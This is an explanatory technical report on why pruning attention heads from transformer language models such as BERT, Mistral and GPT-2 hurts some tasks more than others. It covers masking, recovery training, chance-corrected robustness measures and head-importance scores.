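# Why pruning the same transformer hurts some language tasks more than others

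## Attention heads, layers and what it means to remove them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Pruning means removing parts of a trained transformer, usually to make it smaller and faster, and how much this hurts performance depends a good deal on the task. In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They switched off a random 90% of its attention heads, the units that carry information from one place in a text to another, then trained what was left on one task at a time. On QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, accuracy fell 9.9 points, from 91.66% to 81.80%. On QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, it fell 3.8 points, from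 91.22% to 87.44%.

Each figure is an average over three random draws of heads. The standard deviation for BERT was about 0.8% of the score, so an unlucky draw is unlikely to explain a gap of six points. Understanding what might explain it requires knowing what a head does and what remains when it is removed.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the common BERT-base model. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, in which each layer is made of sublayers. An attention sublayer mixes information across positions in the text. A feed-forward sublayer (often called an MLP) then runs the same small network on each position's vector separately.

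Attention is therefore the only way one word can affect how the model treats another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a transformer that has no layers. It predicts the next token from the current one alone, so it can learn at most which tokens tend to follow which. Adding only feed-forward sublayers would not help much, because they would process each word more elaborately but still without access to its neighbours.

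A sublayer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result back, an arrangement known as a residual connection. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the vector at one position goes through layer *l* like this:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l, \qquad x^l = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x^{\text{mid}})$$

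The vector leaving the last layer is the original token vector plus everything the sublayers have added to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Real models also rescale the vectors before or after each sublayer.

The running sum makes pruning possible. If a sublayer is removed, the next one still receives a vector of the right size, with one term missing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that contributions added to a shared stream can influence any later part of the model, including parts many layers away. Removing a head therefore deletes its direct contribution to the prediction and also changes the input to every later component that used its output. The direct contribution is easy to calculate because, as Ferrando and colleagues show, the model's raw output scores split into one term per head, one per feed-forward sublayer and one for the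 original token. Measuring the total effect requires running the model without the head.

### Multi-head attention and the mask

Every attention sublayer contains several heads working in parallel, 12 in BERT-base and so 144 in the whole model. For each position *i*, head *h* computes a weight for every position *j* that it has access to, and then takes a weighted sum:

$$a^h_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q^h x_i)\cdot(W_K^h x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{Att}_h(x)_i = W_O^h \sum_j a^h_{ij}\, W_V^h x_j$$

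Training sets the head's four *W* matrices. *W_Q* and *W_K* produce a "query" for position *i* and a "key" for position *j*, and the better the two match, the larger the weight. The softmax function makes the weights positive and scales them to add up to 1. *W_V* and *W_O* determine what the head copies from the positions with large weights and in what form it adds this to position *i*. The query and key vectors have length *d_h*, which is 64 in the original transformer.

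Vaswani and colleagues described the heads' results as vectors laid end to end and multiplied by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same result as adding up the heads:

$$\text{MHAtt}(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{Att}_h(x)$$

Once attention is a sum, switching a head off is simple. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each term by a mask variable ξ (the Greek letter xi) that is either 1 or 0:

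$$\text{MHAtt}(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h\,\text{Att}_h(x), \qquad \xi_h \in \{0,1\}$$

When every ξ is 1, the model is unchanged. Setting one ξ to 0 removes only the corresponding head. Budhraja and colleagues used the same mask and chose at random which values to set to 0. The mask is also the basis of a common importance score, which estimates how much the model's error changes when ξ changes.

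Masking a head doesn't save computing time, because the computer may still calculate the head's output before discarding it. Speeding up the model requires deleting the head's matrices. Michel and colleagues did this for half of BERT's heads and processed up to 17.5% more examples per second, though only when they fed the model many examples at once. Masking and deleting a head produce the same predictions, so a masked head counts as removed when measuring accuracy.

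Setting a head's output to zero is not quite neutral, however. An unmasked head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it nearly always contributes something, and the later layers were trained with that contribution present. Some of the damage from masking may come from giving those layers inputs unlike any in training, rather than from losing information the task needed.

### Heads, sublayers and whole layers

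The unit of removal varies between studies, and the word "layer" hides a lot of the variation. These are the main cases:

- One head: a single term drops out of one attention sum.
- An attention sublayer: all the heads of a layer go, and its feed-forward sublayer stays and works directly on the output of the layer before.
- A feed-forward sublayer: the heads stay, and the processing of each separate position goes.
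- A whole layer, or "block": both sublayers go.

Budhraja and colleagues report results for BERT with its "top 6" layers pruned, by which they mean six attention sublayers. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) describes removing entire layers from large models such as Llama-2-70B, so pruning six layers is a quite different operation in the two studies.

*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of removing attention and feed-forward sublayers from Mistral-7B, an openly available language model. Removing eight attention sublayers shrank the model from 7.1 to 6.8 billion parameters, and its average score on five multiple-choice tests went from 69.3% to 69.8%. Removing eight feed-forward sublayers instead left 5.7 billion parameters and an average of 64.3%. A feed-forward sublayer in this model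 is more than four times the size of an attention sublayer, so part of the difference is due to removing more of the model.

The size of the feed-forward effect is much less settled than its direction. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Mistral's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, dropped from above 60% to below 30% after only four feed-forward sublayers were removed. He et al. removed eight, and accuracy on the same exam fell by three points. The choice of sublayers could plausibly explain the difference, but the two figures are too far apart for either to serve as a general estimate. In both sets of results, Mistral can lose many attention sublayers with little effect on its multiple-choice scores.

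### Masking at test time and pruning with recovery training

After removing some heads, a researcher can score the model immediately, or first train it further so that the remaining parts adjust to their removal. This further training is called retraining, fine-tuning or "healing", among other names. This report calls it recovery training.

People often compare pruning results obtained with and without later fine-tuning, but they shouldn't. Michel and colleagues masked BERT's heads at test time, starting with the least important by their score, and did no fine-tuning afterward. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, they could remove about 40% of the heads without noticeable harm, but accuracy dropped sharply beyond that. Budhraja and colleagues removed half of the heads at random, fine-tuned the pruned model for 10 epochs (passes through the task's training examples),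 and lost only 0.7 points on the same task. Because only one of the pruned models was fine-tuned, these results don't show that choosing heads at random works better than choosing them by importance.

*Know What You Don't Need* (2020) separates the effect of how heads are chosen for pruning from the effect of training afterwards. Pruning a finished BERT by Michel's importance score, with no further training, gave worse results overall than random pruning followed by ordinary fine-tuning. When retraining was added, most of the importance-based results beat random pruning and came close to the full model, so the apparent advantage of random pruning came from the training.

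Masking a head at test time shows whether a particular trained network uses it, while pruning with recovery training shows whether a network without that head can still learn the task. A head can matter a great deal by one test and hardly at all by the other. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) makes the same distinction between a head's importance when all other heads are held fixed and its importance when they are free to adapt. It warns that in the second case, if the surviving heads change too much during training, they no longer correspond to the heads of the original model, and findings about them may not apply to it.

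The opening contrast between QNLI and QQP is about recovery, since it measures the losses that BERT's remaining 14 or so heads could not make up for, even after training. QQP has about 364,000 training examples and QNLI about 105,000, so ten epochs gave the pruned model roughly three and a half times as much training on QQP. That could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because MNLI has even more training examples than QQP and still lost 8.6 points at 90% pruning.

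### Three types of model

Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer as an encoder-decoder model for translation. Its encoder processes the source sentence, and every position can attend to every other. Its decoder writes the translation one token at a time. The decoder's heads attend to the tokens written so far, and an extra sublayer, encoder-decoder attention, brings in information from the source sentence. Pruning can therefore remove heads from three kinds of attention: within the encoder, within the decoder, and between the two.

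BERT is an encoder-only model. It processes a whole text at once and, with a small classifier on top, outputs a label. Decoder-only models, such as the GPT, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, have no encoder and predict the next token from the earlier ones. Most large language models today are decoder-only.

Much of the pruning research from 2019 and 2020 used BERT and translation models, while most recent work uses decoder-only models that are many times larger. Researchers normally fine-tune BERT separately for each task, so "the same BERT" on QNLI and on QQP means two sets of final weights trained from one starting point. They typically test a decoder-only model on every task with a single set of weights, so its scores on different tasks come from the same pruned network.

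### The tasks and their scores

Six of the tasks in the table below come from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests that Wang, Singh and colleagues compiled in *GLUE: A Multi-Task Benchmark* (2018). Two of the later tasks are HellaSwag, from *HellaSwag* by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), and GSM8K, from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021). The last column gives the chance level, which is the score for guessing or for always giving the most common answer. For the GLUE tasks scored by accuracy, this level follows from the class shares that *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) lists for the development sets, the portions with public answers.

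| Task | What the model does | Score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Decides whether a sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another | Accuracy | 35.5% |
| QNLI | Decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | Accuracy | 50.5% |
| QQP | Decides whether two questions mean the same | Accuracy and F1 | 63.2% accuracy |
| SST-2 | Labels a sentence from a film review positive or negative | Accuracy | 50.9% |
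| CoLA | Decides whether a sentence is grammatical | Matthews correlation, from −1 to 1 | 0 |
| MRPC | Decides whether two sentences from the news mean the same | Accuracy and F1 | 68.4% accuracy |
| AG News | Sorts a news item into one of four topics | Accuracy | 25% |
| Machine translation | Writes a sentence in another language | BLEU, the overlap with a human translation, from 0 to 100 | Near 0 |
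| MMLU | Answers exam questions with four options | Accuracy | 25% |
| HellaSwag | Picks the right continuation of a short text out of four | Accuracy | 25% |
| GSM8K | Writes out the solution to a school maths problem | Share of correct final answers | Near 0 |
| HumanEval | Writes a short Python function from a description | Share of programs that pass tests | Near 0 |
| Key-value retrieval | Finds the value that goes with a given key | Accuracy | Depends on the number of options |

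F1 combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. A broken model can still get a high F1. On MRPC, a model that answers "yes" to everything scores about 81 out of 100. MRPC's development set also has only 408 pairs, so a single pair moves accuracy by about a quarter of a point. Budhraja and colleagues left out both MRPC and CoLA because earlier work had found noisy results on them.

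GSM8K problems take two to eight steps of arithmetic. Scoring checks only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number counts as correct. Even so, writing out the steps helps models reach the right answer. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the answer, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

MMLU is awkward because researchers can score it in more than one way. They can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the four options, which takes a single step, or let it write text until it reaches an answer. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) used both methods with the same questions and models, and the layers that seemed to matter differed between the two.

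## How much each task loses

The gap between QNLI and QQP in the opening example was measured at a single pruning level, 90%. With half the heads removed, the two losses differ by only 1.3 points. Robustness to pruning is therefore better described by a curve that plots the task's score, *s(p)*, against the share of heads removed, *p*, where *s*(0) is the intact model's score. For a robust task, the curve stays flat until a large share of heads is gone, then falls gently.

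Researchers usually reduce each curve to one number because whole curves are hard to compare. Some report how far the score falls when a fixed share is removed, and others report the largest share they can remove without exceeding a tolerable loss. The two methods can rank tasks differently if the curves cross, and the second also depends on how much loss is considered tolerable. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020), a review of 81 papers that mostly prune image networks, found that many papers measured only one point on each curve. It recommends at least five points per curve, with means and standard deviations.

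### Limits without retraining

Michel and colleagues reported tolerable shares. Masking heads at test time in steps of 10%, in the order of their gradient-based importance score, gave these limits:

| Task | Heads removable without noticeable loss | Score used |
|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | 20% | BLEU |
| MNLI | 40% | Accuracy |
| CoLA | 50% | Matthews correlation |
| MRPC | 50% | F1 |
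| SST-2 | 60% | Accuracy |

The limits are rough because they come from looking at plotted curves, "noticeable" has no fixed threshold, and 50% and 60% are a single pruning step apart.

Translation looks much more fragile than the other tasks, but it was tested on a different model. That model has 288 heads (three kinds of attention, each with six layers of 16 heads), twice as many as BERT. Removing 20% of its heads or 40% of BERT's means removing about 58 heads in either case, so translation would be level with MNLI if we compared the number of heads removed instead of the percentage. The result also depends on how much loss is acceptable. On a smaller German–English model, Michel and colleagues could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the original BLEU score. Someone willing to accept that visible loss would conclude that translation is fairly robust.

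### Random pruning with retraining

Budhraja and colleagues repeated their random pruning and recovery training of BERT at every level from 10% to 90%. These are the average accuracies, rounded to one decimal place:

| Heads removed | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.7 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 92.9 |
| 10% | 83.7 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| 20% | 82.8 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 92.3 |
| 30% | 82.9 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 92.5 |
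| 40% | 82.5 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| 50% | 83.0 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| 60% | 81.4 | 90.6 | 87.3 | 91.9 |
| 70% | 80.4 | 89.8 | 86.9 | 90.9 |
| 80% | 78.9 | 90.0 | 86.4 | 90.0 |
| 90% | 75.1 | 87.4 | 81.8 | 87.1 |

All four curves are nearly flat up to 50%. After that, QNLI drops first, losing 2.7 points between 50% and 60%, while QQP barely moves until the last step. MNLI scores higher at 50% than at 40%, and QQP scores higher at 80% than at 70%. These gains are probably noise rather than a benefit of removing more heads, so differences of half a point between neighbouring rows don't mean much.

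The table also shows how much the choice of tolerance can matter. With a tolerance of one point, QQP and SST-2 both reach 60% pruning. With a tolerance of two points, QQP reaches 80%, but SST-2 stays at 60% because its unrounded loss at 70% is 2.02 points.

Translation models can lose much less when they are retrained after pruning. Budhraja and colleagues also pruned English–Russian and English–German models at random, trained them for another 30 epochs, and lost at most 0.15 BLEU with 60% of the heads removed. With only one head left in each attention sublayer, the models lost 1.62 and 1.03 BLEU, from starting scores of 29.09 and 27.95. The languages, the model size and the way of choosing heads all differ from the earlier experiment, so retraining may not explain the whole contrast. Still, the 20% limit does not hold for translation in general.

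### Correcting for chance

With 90% of heads removed, QQP loses 3.8 points and the next best task, SST-2, loses 5.8, so QQP seems clearly the most robust. But a QQP model that ignores its input and always answers "different" already gets 63.2%, so its accuracy had less far to fall. A fairer measure is how much of the score above chance level survives. If *c* is the chance level, then:

$$R(p) = \frac{s(p) - c}{s(0) - c}$$

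*R* is 1 for the intact model and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On QQP, the intact BERT scores 28.0 points above chance and the pruned one 24.2, so the pruned model keeps 86.5% of the intact model's margin over chance. The same calculation for SST-2 gives 86.3%. QQP therefore no longer has a clear lead, and the remaining 0.2-point difference is far too small to mean anything, because a standard deviation of 0.8% in the QQP score is about 2.4 percentage points of *R*.

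Corrections like this are common. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) uses the same scale, with 0 for guessing and 1 for the full model, to measure the effect of skipping layers in the language model Llama2-7B. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) instead divides accuracy above chance by the distance from chance to a perfect score, (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *a* is accuracy and *b* is chance. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes a similar 0-to-100 scale for ranking models. A scale that ends at a perfect score is good for comparing models, but a pruned model's score on it depends on both the damage from pruning and how good the model was originally. Dividing that score by the intact model's score on the same scale gives *R* again.

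Papers define chance accuracy differently. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* uses the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, while *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses uniform guessing, which would be 50% on any two-way task. *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) points out that uniform guessing depends only on the number of options, while the most common answer depends on which examples are in the test. The choice hardly matters for MNLI, QNLI and SST-2 because their answers are nearly balanced, but it determines whether QQP is ahead of SST-2 or level with it.

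A third possible baseline is a simple model that averages word vectors and has no attention at all. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, list its accuracy as 57% on MNLI, 75% on QQP, 62% on QNLI and 79% on SST-2. Putting each baseline into the formula for *R* gives these results at 90% pruning:

| Task | Points lost | Kept above commonest answer | Kept above uniform guessing | Kept above word averaging |
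|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 8.6 | 82% | 83% | 68% |
| QQP | 3.8 | 87% | 91% | 77% |
| QNLI | 9.9 | 76% | 76% | 67% |
| SST-2 | 5.8 | 86% | 87% | 58% |

In the last column, SST-2 goes from one of the most robust tasks to the least robust. Individual words are such a good guide to whether a film review is positive that BERT's advantage over a crude model was only about 14 points, and pruning removed nearly six of them. I wouldn't rely on the exact order, since small errors matter a lot when the advantage is this small. But the drop suggests that SST-2's good scores after pruning are due in large part to how easy the task is.

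QNLI does badly on every measure in the table. Relative to always guessing the most common answer, it is also the worst of the four tasks at every pruning level from 20% up, though only slightly at 30%. So QNLI still does worse than QQP after this correction, but QQP no longer does better than SST-2.

For models without recovery training, the right baseline is usually the score from always giving the most common answer, because broken models often end up with that score. Prasanna and colleagues cut BERT down to a small random selection of heads and feed-forward sublayers and tested five copies per task without retraining. Accuracy averaged 63% on QQP, with almost no variation, and 50% on both QNLI and SST-2. On MRPC, the average was far below the 68% for always answering "yes", at 39% with a standard deviation of 16 points. Four copies that always answered "no" and one that always answered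 "yes" would produce exactly those figures, which suggests that a broken model gives one answer to everything, but not necessarily the most common one.

A tolerance set as a percentage of the full score also allows different losses on different tasks. Prasanna and colleagues pruned each task's model for as long as it kept 90% of the full score. On CoLA, where chance is 0, this allows the model to lose a tenth of its advantage over chance. On QQP, it allows accuracy to fall from 91% to about 82%, which is a third of the model's advantage over chance.

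F1 can stay high even when a model has stopped doing the task. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, and then removed half its heads without retraining. Their best method for choosing heads left SST-2 accuracy at 89.6% and MRPC F1 at 81.4, while with other methods MRPC F1 fell as low as 0.0. Always answering "yes" on MRPC gives an F1 of about 81, and always answering "no" gives 0, so the models that scored 81.4 and 0.0 may both have stopped doing the task, although Dewage and colleagues take the 81.4 as a sign of resilience. Accuracy on MRPC would have helped to show whether they had. On RTE, a small two-way entailment task, every method ended at 47.3%, which is about what a model gets by always giving the less common answer.

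### Different copies, small tests and different scores

The four BERT curves describe four separately fine-tuned copies, so the differences in robustness that remain after correcting for chance could come from how each training run happened to go. Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned BERT five times on each task, changing only the random seed, and pruned each copy by importance. The surviving heads varied considerably from copy to copy, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.15 and 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Reporting losses relative to the intact model doesn't fully solve this. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* found that some starting models are easier to prune than others even with the same method.

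Choosing at random which parts to keep adds more variation, especially without retraining, so a single curve from one random draw without retraining would be nearly useless for comparing tasks. When Prasanna and colleagues kept a random part of BERT the same size as the part importance pruning had kept, MNLI accuracy averaged 64% before retraining, with a standard deviation of 19 points. After retraining, it averaged 79%, with a standard deviation of 8 points.

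SST-2's development set has only 872 sentences, so near 87% accuracy the sampling error is about 1.1 points, regardless of which heads are pruned. Most of the changes in the SST-2 column up to 50% pruning come from a handful of sentences. Michel and colleagues raised a similar worry about their single-head ablations, which used rather small test sets. They repeated the ablations on text from other sources and found a correlation above 0.5 between the effects of removing each head on the original test sets and on the new text. This gives some support to their findings about which heads matter, but it doesn't show how much pruning it takes before accuracy starts to fall.

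BLEU, accuracy and Matthews correlation use different units. Subtracting the chance score from each sets chance performance to zero, but losing half of the adjusted score still doesn't mean the same decline on each metric.

Researchers can avoid the problem of separate copies by training one model on several tasks at once, or by testing a language model with no fine-tuning. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning, switching off heads in an order set by how much they seemed to help each prediction. The model collapsed on completing strings in computer code after losing 200 heads, and on predicting the end of a line after losing 400. Fine-tuning can't explain this difference, but each task also had its own ordering of heads.

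In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) tested GPT-2 on two tasks and removed the same attention heads for both, starting with those that had the smallest query weights. In the name task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and John gave a drink to someone, and should continue with "Mary". In the year task, it reads that something lasted from a certain year and should continue with a later one. Besides accuracy, they measured the logit difference, which is how much higher the model's raw output scores are for right answers than for wrong ones.

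| Heads removed | Name: accuracy | Name: logit difference | Year: accuracy | Year: logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.8% | 2.94 | 94.0% | 2.86 |
| 30% | 51.4% | 0.20 | 66.1% | 1.20 |
| 50% | 45.7% | −0.20 | 53.5% | 0.92 |
| 70% | 47.9% | −0.11 | 17.7% | −0.09 |

By 30%, the model had lost nearly all its ability on the name task but still did the year task fairly well. The name task looks much more robust when judged by accuracy at 70%, but it is a choice between two names, so random guessing would get 50%.

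The chance level for the year task is less clear. Pruning feed-forward neurons instead of heads reduced the model's accuracy on it to 0.0%, which suggests that a broken model can score zero. If chance is zero, the model keeps 19% of its score at 70% pruning, and the ranking of the two tasks is reversed. The best constant answer is not a useful baseline, because always ending the year in 99 would be almost perfect.

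The year task does better on logit difference at 30% and 50%, and both tasks are lost on that measure at 70%. Logit difference and accuracy don't always agree, even within one task. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 70% of heads at random, year accuracy was 8.2%, lower than in the table, but the logit difference was 0.32, higher than in the table. Accuracy depends only on the model's top answer, while the logit difference averages over all the right and wrong years, so a model can score later years higher on average and still rank a wrong year first.

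## What makes a head important

The GPT-2 experiment above removed heads in order of their query weights, and Michel and colleagues removed BERT's heads in order of a gradient-based score. A different order could have changed either curve. Researchers can't determine a head's importance directly from the network, so they have to estimate it, and two reasonable estimates can rank the same head at opposite ends of the list.

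### Masking one head at a time

The most direct measure of a head's importance is the change in the model's score when that head alone is masked. Michel and colleagues masked each of the 96 encoder heads in turn in their English–French translation model, which scores 36.05 BLEU intact. Only eight of the removals changed BLEU significantly (at the 1% level), and four of those raised it. The largest loss was 0.53 BLEU and the largest gain 0.24.

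At the 1% level, about one of the 96 heads would pass the test by chance, so most of the eight effects are probably real. Around 70 of the 96 changes were increases, nearly all too small to distinguish from noise, so ranking the heads by these numbers is close to arbitrary except at the two ends.

BLEU and accuracy only change when the model's output changes. The loss, which measures how little probability the model gave to the right answer, also registers a drop in confidence. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, therefore score each head by the average rise in loss when they mask it:

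$$\Delta_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}(x;\,\xi_h = 0) - \mathcal{L}(x;\,\xi_h = 1)\right]$$

They computed this for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 384 to 768 problems from GSM8K and two other sets of reasoning questions. Masking a head sometimes made the loss jump on just a few problems, so they split the problems into three or five groups, averaged within each group and took the median of the averages. This makes the ranking steadier, but it can hide a head that matters a great deal for a few problems. The score also pools the three question sets, so it doesn't describe any one task.

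Single-head masking tests each head with every other head still in place. If two heads do the same job, masking either one barely hurts performance, so both look unimportant, although removing both could hurt it a lot. The method is also slow because it takes a separate evaluation for each head, which means 144 for BERT and 1,024 for a model like Llama-3-8B.

### The gradient score

Michel and colleagues avoided those evaluations by treating the mask variable ξ as a dial. Instead of turning it from 1 to 0, they calculated how fast the loss changes when the dial moves slightly away from 1:

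$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

The derivative has a simple form. Write *M* for the output of the attention sublayer, which is the sum of ξ_k Att_k over all its heads. The loss depends on ξ_h only through *M*, and raising ξ_h by a small amount adds that fraction of the head's output to *M*. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h} = \text{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial M}$$

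With every ξ at 1, a small change to Att_h changes *M* by exactly the same amount, so the gradient with respect to *M* equals the gradient with respect to the head's own output. This gives the form in which papers usually print the score:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\text{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \text{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

For a text with many positions, the score is the absolute value of the sum of the products over all positions. A head gets a high score if its output is large and points in a direction to which the loss is sensitive. If the loss is not sensitive to that direction, the head scores zero, however large its output.

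One forward and one backward pass through the model score all heads at once, using about as much compute as a training step. Michel and colleagues also tried removing heads in the order of their single-head ablation results, but the gradient order preserved the model's task score better. Although the gradient only approximates what ablation measures, most of the ablation differences were within the noise, and neither method accounts for how the heads work together.

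The approximation takes the slope at ξ = 1 and assumes that the loss keeps changing at that rate down to ξ = 0. Suppose a head makes the model so certain of an answer that turning the head down by a tenth changes nothing. Its slope is near zero, yet removing it entirely might change the answer. Sheth and colleagues argue more generally that a large gradient doesn't guarantee that removing a head hurts, and a small one doesn't guarantee that the head is redundant. But their results are mixed evidence that masking is a better guide. They used masking scores to decide which individual weights to remove from Llama-3-8B, and compared this with Wanda, a method based on the size of weights and their inputs. On GSM8K, the model pruned by masking scores got 71.5% to Wanda's 59.5% with a tenth of the weights removed, but 65.4% to Wanda's 72.1% with a fifth removed.

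One remedy for the straight-line problem is to measure the slope at several points. Self-attention attribution, described in *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026), does this by scaling a layer's attention weights up from zero in steps and averaging the gradients along the way. *Greedy-Gnorm* also points out that gradients are only valid for the model that produced them. Removing one head changes the inputs to later layers, which changes the other heads' scores, so *Greedy-Gnorm* recomputes the scores after each removal.

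### A small example

A hypothetical model has two layers of three heads each and is tested on two texts. The first two columns of numbers below give the estimated rise in loss from removing each head, which is minus the derivative. A negative number means that removing the head would lower the loss.

| Head | Text 1 | Text 2 | Plain average | Gradient score | Score after scaling within the layer |
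|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Lower 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Lower 3 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Upper 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Upper 2 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Upper 3 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Upper 3 shows why the absolute value is needed. The head strongly affects both texts, but in opposite directions, so without the absolute value its effects would average to zero and it would be among the first heads pruned. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial for preventing this kind of cancellation.

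The gradient score measures how strongly a head affects the loss, but not whether the effect is good. Removing the head Upper 2, for example, would help on both texts, but its score is 0.10, five times that of Lower 1, whose removal would hurt.

The last column shows a further step in Michel and colleagues' method. Following a recommendation from earlier work on image networks, they divided each head's score by the length of its layer's list of scores, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares:

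$$\hat I_h = \frac{I_h}{\sqrt{\sum_{k} I_k^2}}$$

where the sum runs over the heads of the same layer. The lower layer's scores have length 0.03 and the upper layer's 0.90, so after division both have length 1.

Scaling removes most of the information about which layer matters more. The lower layer has 0.05 of the total raw gradient score of 1.35, or about 4%, but 54% of the total after scaling. Its share exceeds half only because its scores are more even than the upper layer's. A scaled layer of three heads has a total of 1 if one head has all the importance and about 1.73 if all three are equal. For BERT's 12 heads, the range is from 1 to about 3.46. A layer profile drawn from scaled scores therefore reflects how evenly importance is spread within each layer, and is almost unrelated to how much the layers contribute.

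Scaling also changes which heads pruning removes. Removing three of the six by raw score removes every head in the lower layer. Removing three by scaled score takes Upper 2, Lower 3 and Upper 3, whose combined raw score is ten times that of the lower layer's heads. Scaling can still be useful in practice because it prevents pruning from removing a whole layer just because all its scores are low. But two papers that both report pruning "by gradient importance" may have removed quite different heads if only one of them scaled the scores.

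### Relevance propagation and learned gates

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot et al., 2019) estimated the importance of heads in translation models without using the loss. It used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the raw output score of the model's top-ranked token and traces it backwards through the network. At each step, the method divides the score among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If inputs of 3 and 1 add up to 4, they receive three quarters and one quarter of the score assigned to that sum. A head's relevance is the total score that reaches its output, averaged over all the tokens in a set of translations.

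The method assumes that such shares are meaningful even where the network isn't a simple sum. Voita and colleagues' version ignores non-linear activation functions, such as those in the feed-forward sublayers. The method also measures a head's contribution to whatever the model predicts, so a head that helps produce a wrong translation counts as relevant. Voita and colleagues scaled the relevance of the heads in each layer to a fixed total, so their scores can't show how importance varies between layers.

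Within most layers, relevance was concentrated in a few of the eight heads. Voita and colleagues looked at what these heads attended to and found three kinds:

- Positional heads give their largest attention weight to the token just before or just after the current one at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads link words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. In the English–Russian model, the best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, against 41% for always choosing the most common relative position.
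- One head in the first layer attends to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it picked out the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that had a fairly uncommon word.

A head with an easily described pattern isn't necessarily important, so they tested the same heads by pruning. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and continued training the model with a penalty for open gates:

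$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{h} P(g_h \neq 0)$$

During training, each gate takes a random value from a distribution that can produce exactly 0 or 1. The penalty is the sum of the probabilities that the gates are not zero, because a simple count of open gates has no gradient to train on. Training adjusts these probabilities, and nearly every gate ended up either almost always open or almost always closed. A larger penalty weight λ leaves fewer heads.

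The first experiments gated only the 48 encoder heads and froze the decoder so that it could not compensate for the lost heads. On news and similar text, ten encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full English–Russian model. On subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU. When 17 heads remained in the subtitle model, they still included every kind Voita and colleagues had identified. With fewer heads, some took on extra roles, and positional heads began to track syntax as well.

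The weights keep changing while the gates close, so a surviving head may no longer do what it did before, as with any recovery training. Other sets of heads might also have worked. With gates on all three kinds of attention, the English–Russian model kept 58 of its 144 heads and lost 0.24 BLEU. The translation models that Budhraja and colleagues pruned at random lost less BLEU with about the same share of heads removed. This shows that translation quality can recover without keeping a carefully chosen set of heads, but not that random choice is better, because the training differed.

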